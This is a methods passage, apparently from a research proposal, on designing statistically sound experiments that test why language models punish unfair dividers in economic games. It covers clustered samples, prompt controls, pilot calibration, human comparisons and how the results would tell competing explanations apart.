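These calculations assume independent trials, but answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence about how a model responds to observers in general. A researcher could give a model one public prompt and one private prompt 150 times each and show convincingly that the two produce different rates, but the difference might still come from an incidental phrase in one of them. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research on language models, explains that repeated answers may be independent samples of one model's responses, but that counting them as separate participants exaggerates the sample size.

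Small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's answers, and even thousands of answers to one version of the prompt would not reveal this. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites a test of reasoning about false beliefs in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5 per cent to zero when an object was on a box instead of in it.

Survey researchers measure the cost of related answers with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

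design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of related answers in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent answers that would give an equally precise estimate. The table shows the effective sample size for 300 answers if ρ is 0.1.

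| Scenarios | Answers per scenario | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 30.9 | 10 |
| 15 | 20 | 2.9 | 103 |
| 60 | 5 | 1.4 | 214 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.0 | 300 |

The loss can be large in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for this clustering tripled the standard error of a model's average score, which has the same effect as dividing the sample size by nine. Asking each question repeatedly helps only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the average score, but no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds.

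*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them as a single cluster, so the proposed experiment needs different scenarios as well as different wordings. It could use 60 scenarios, with five paraphrases of each, in which the players divide resources such as irrigation water, time on a machine or storage space. According to *GYROval*, the standard methods of correcting for clustering usually need at least about 50 clusters.

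Each scenario should appear in all 54 combinations, so that the researcher can calculate a cue's effect within each scenario and then average across scenarios. Miller recommends the same approach for comparing two models on the same questions. It removes from the comparison any overall differences in how much punishment the scenarios attract. If the scores in two conditions have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 across scenarios, this halves the variance of the estimated difference.

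One answer to each paraphrase in each combination gives 60 × 5 × 54 = 16,200 answers per model, or 300 per combination. To test whether payment matters more when the future is longer, the researcher can pool answers across the two versions of the game and the three numbers of observers, which gives 1,800 answers in each of the four groups. That is enough to detect the smaller interaction if the design effect is at most 1.5. The seven extra conditions and their comparisons add at most 4,200 answers if the model is always the victim.

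Each model needs a separate analysis. A multilevel regression can estimate the average effect of a cue in one model while allowing the effect to vary between scenarios. Treating the models as a sample from all language models would require many more of them. *GYROval* warns that with 11 to 20 models, a test designed to have a 5 per cent false positive rate has a rate of 8 to 12 per cent. If an effect appears in four out of five models, the result therefore applies only to those five.

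The number of tests is another source of false positives. Testing seven conditions in four models makes 28 tests, of which 1.4 on average would be significant by chance. Lin advises researchers to decide before they start how they will handle this and when they will stop collecting data.

### Controls

Experimenters should ask the models how many points to "remove" and should not name a well-known game in the prompts. Ufeoshi and colleagues told the models that they were playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which could lead a model to draw on what it has learned about that game. To check the effect of the neutral wording, experimenters could use "fee" or "punishment" for the same payment in some prompts, as Teo did.

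Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, warns against using famous test items or slightly altered versions of them. She describes the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of everyday knowledge in which a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. By 2020, language models answered more than 90 per cent of the items correctly. But models did better than chance even when researchers deleted the part of the sentence needed to find the answer, so some of their success came from word associations.

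A researcher could run a similar check here by keeping the sentence about observers or the apology and deleting everything about what the observers or the divider can do later. If the cue changes spending as much as it does in the full prompt, the model is probably not using the information about incentives. But the model might fill in the missing information with reasonable guesses, so this check is most useful when the full prompt says that the observers will never meet the model.

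Asking for a number also prevents models from favouring an option because of its position. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared four models' open and multiple-choice answers in five decisions from economic games. The format made a significant difference in 11 of the 20 comparisons. They recommend using open answers where possible and keeping each model's default randomness setting.

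They also recommend comprehension questions for complex tasks. Here, the experimenter could ask whether the divider will learn of the punishment and how many observers will later divide points with the model. If the model answers incorrectly, its decisions don't show whether it would respond to the incentives if it understood them. But the questions may also draw attention to the cues, much as the emotion question increased punishment in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so they should come after the decision or in a separate conversation with the same prompt.

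The researcher should record unreadable answers and refusals in a separate category. Teo's program counted them as zero punishment. Only four of the 12 published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported how common invalid answers were. Discarding them and asking again can also mislead. If a model often refuses to punish somebody who has apologised, the remaining answers will make it look harsher towards apologisers than it is. The researcher should compare the rate of invalid answers between conditions before comparing the amounts of punishment.

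A pilot should set how many points the divider loses for each point spent on punishment. This rate should be chosen separately for each model, so that the model usually spends something but less than the maximum. Results from other studies are a poor guide. In Wang and colleagues' ultimatum game, GPT-4o was willing to accept $1 out of $100 in all 100 trials, whereas its average threshold in Li and Shirado's experiment was 10 out of 100. If a model always spends all 10 points, each point could remove 1 from the divider instead of 3. After the pilot, each model's rate should stay the same in every condition.

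The experiment should test reasoning and personas in separate arms. To test reasoning, the researcher should switch it on and off within the same model. Most runs should have no persona, as Wang and colleagues advise, because personas can have large and unpredictable effects. They significantly changed the lowest acceptable offer in the ultimatum game in 52 per cent of comparisons, but contributions to a public good in only 12.5 per cent. Another arm with personas would show whether Cross and colleagues' audience effect depends on them. Each persona in that arm must appear equally often in every condition.

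Comparing base models with instruction-tuned ones can help trace where a response comes from. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also learned to follow instructions. Teo found that instruction tuning raised first-round contributions more than any other setting in the study. A base model needs a prompt that stops just before the number it should fill in, such as "participant P1 removes". If the base model already punishes more in front of powerless observers, the pattern probably comes from its training text. If only the tuned version does so, later training must have contributed.

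People should play the same game under the same rules. Ivanova points out that researchers often assume how people would respond to a test without trying it on them. Assigning 150 people to each of the seven extra conditions and seven comparison conditions would take 2,100 participants, each making one decision for real money. Lin cautions that comparing the average scores of people and models requires evidence that the test measures the same thing in both. It is safer to compare which changes affect each group than to ask whether a model punishes more than people do.

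### Results that would count against each explanation

It would count against deterrence if a model understood the rules but spent just as much on punishing a divider who could not offend again, became less fair after punishment or never learned of it. Punishing more in front of powerless observers would also count against deterrence. Failing to spend exactly 4 or 6 points would not, because a model that punishes to deter may misestimate the effects of punishment, especially when the prompt gives no figures.

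If a model's spending on punishment changes when only the chance of another round changes, what the divider deserves cannot explain the difference. The researcher could also let a lottery choose the unfair split, as a computer did in Crockett and colleagues' control condition. If the model spends just as much when nobody chose to be unfair, it is not punishing the divider for deserving it. It may be responding to having fewer points than the divider, or spending points whenever a prompt offers the chance.

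Reputation-seeking doesn't explain a model's punishment if the model punishes just as much without observers who can reward it as with them, provided it knows when they are there. It also can't explain anything the model spends on punishment when nobody will ever find out.

The strongest evidence against surface imitation would be if the model both spent less on punishment after a binding commitment that contained no apologetic words and ignored an apology from a program. If the model changed its punishment when there were many rounds with new dividers, but punished the same at 0.2 and 0.8, that would instead suggest category retrieval.

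A model may also punish for more than one reason. Suppose it spends 7 points punishing a divider who can offend again and 4 points punishing one who cannot. Neither deterrence nor desert alone can explain both amounts, because the second divider has no future offence to deter but deserves as much punishment as the first.

### What the model's choices could not settle

Even perfect agreement with the deterrence column would have more than one possible explanation. A model trained on many similar games could have learned a habit detailed enough to produce the same choices. No finite set of tests can rule out every such habit, but the researcher can make this explanation less likely by changing the rates in the prompt so that the best amount moves from 4 points to 8, or by inventing new ways for punishment to fail.

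The model could also be imitating the rational players in game theory textbooks. If so, its punishments might not depend on their deterrent value when a dispute is described in ordinary language.

The experiment can't distinguish punishing offenders because they deserve it from imitating people who believe in desert. Both lead to the same choice in every condition, because a model could also have learned from human writing to ignore a program's apology.

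Lin therefore requires more than behavioural evidence to show that a model and a person produce their choices in the same way. Showing this also requires interventions on the model's internal activity, and the experiment's prompts could provide the matched pairs for those interventions.
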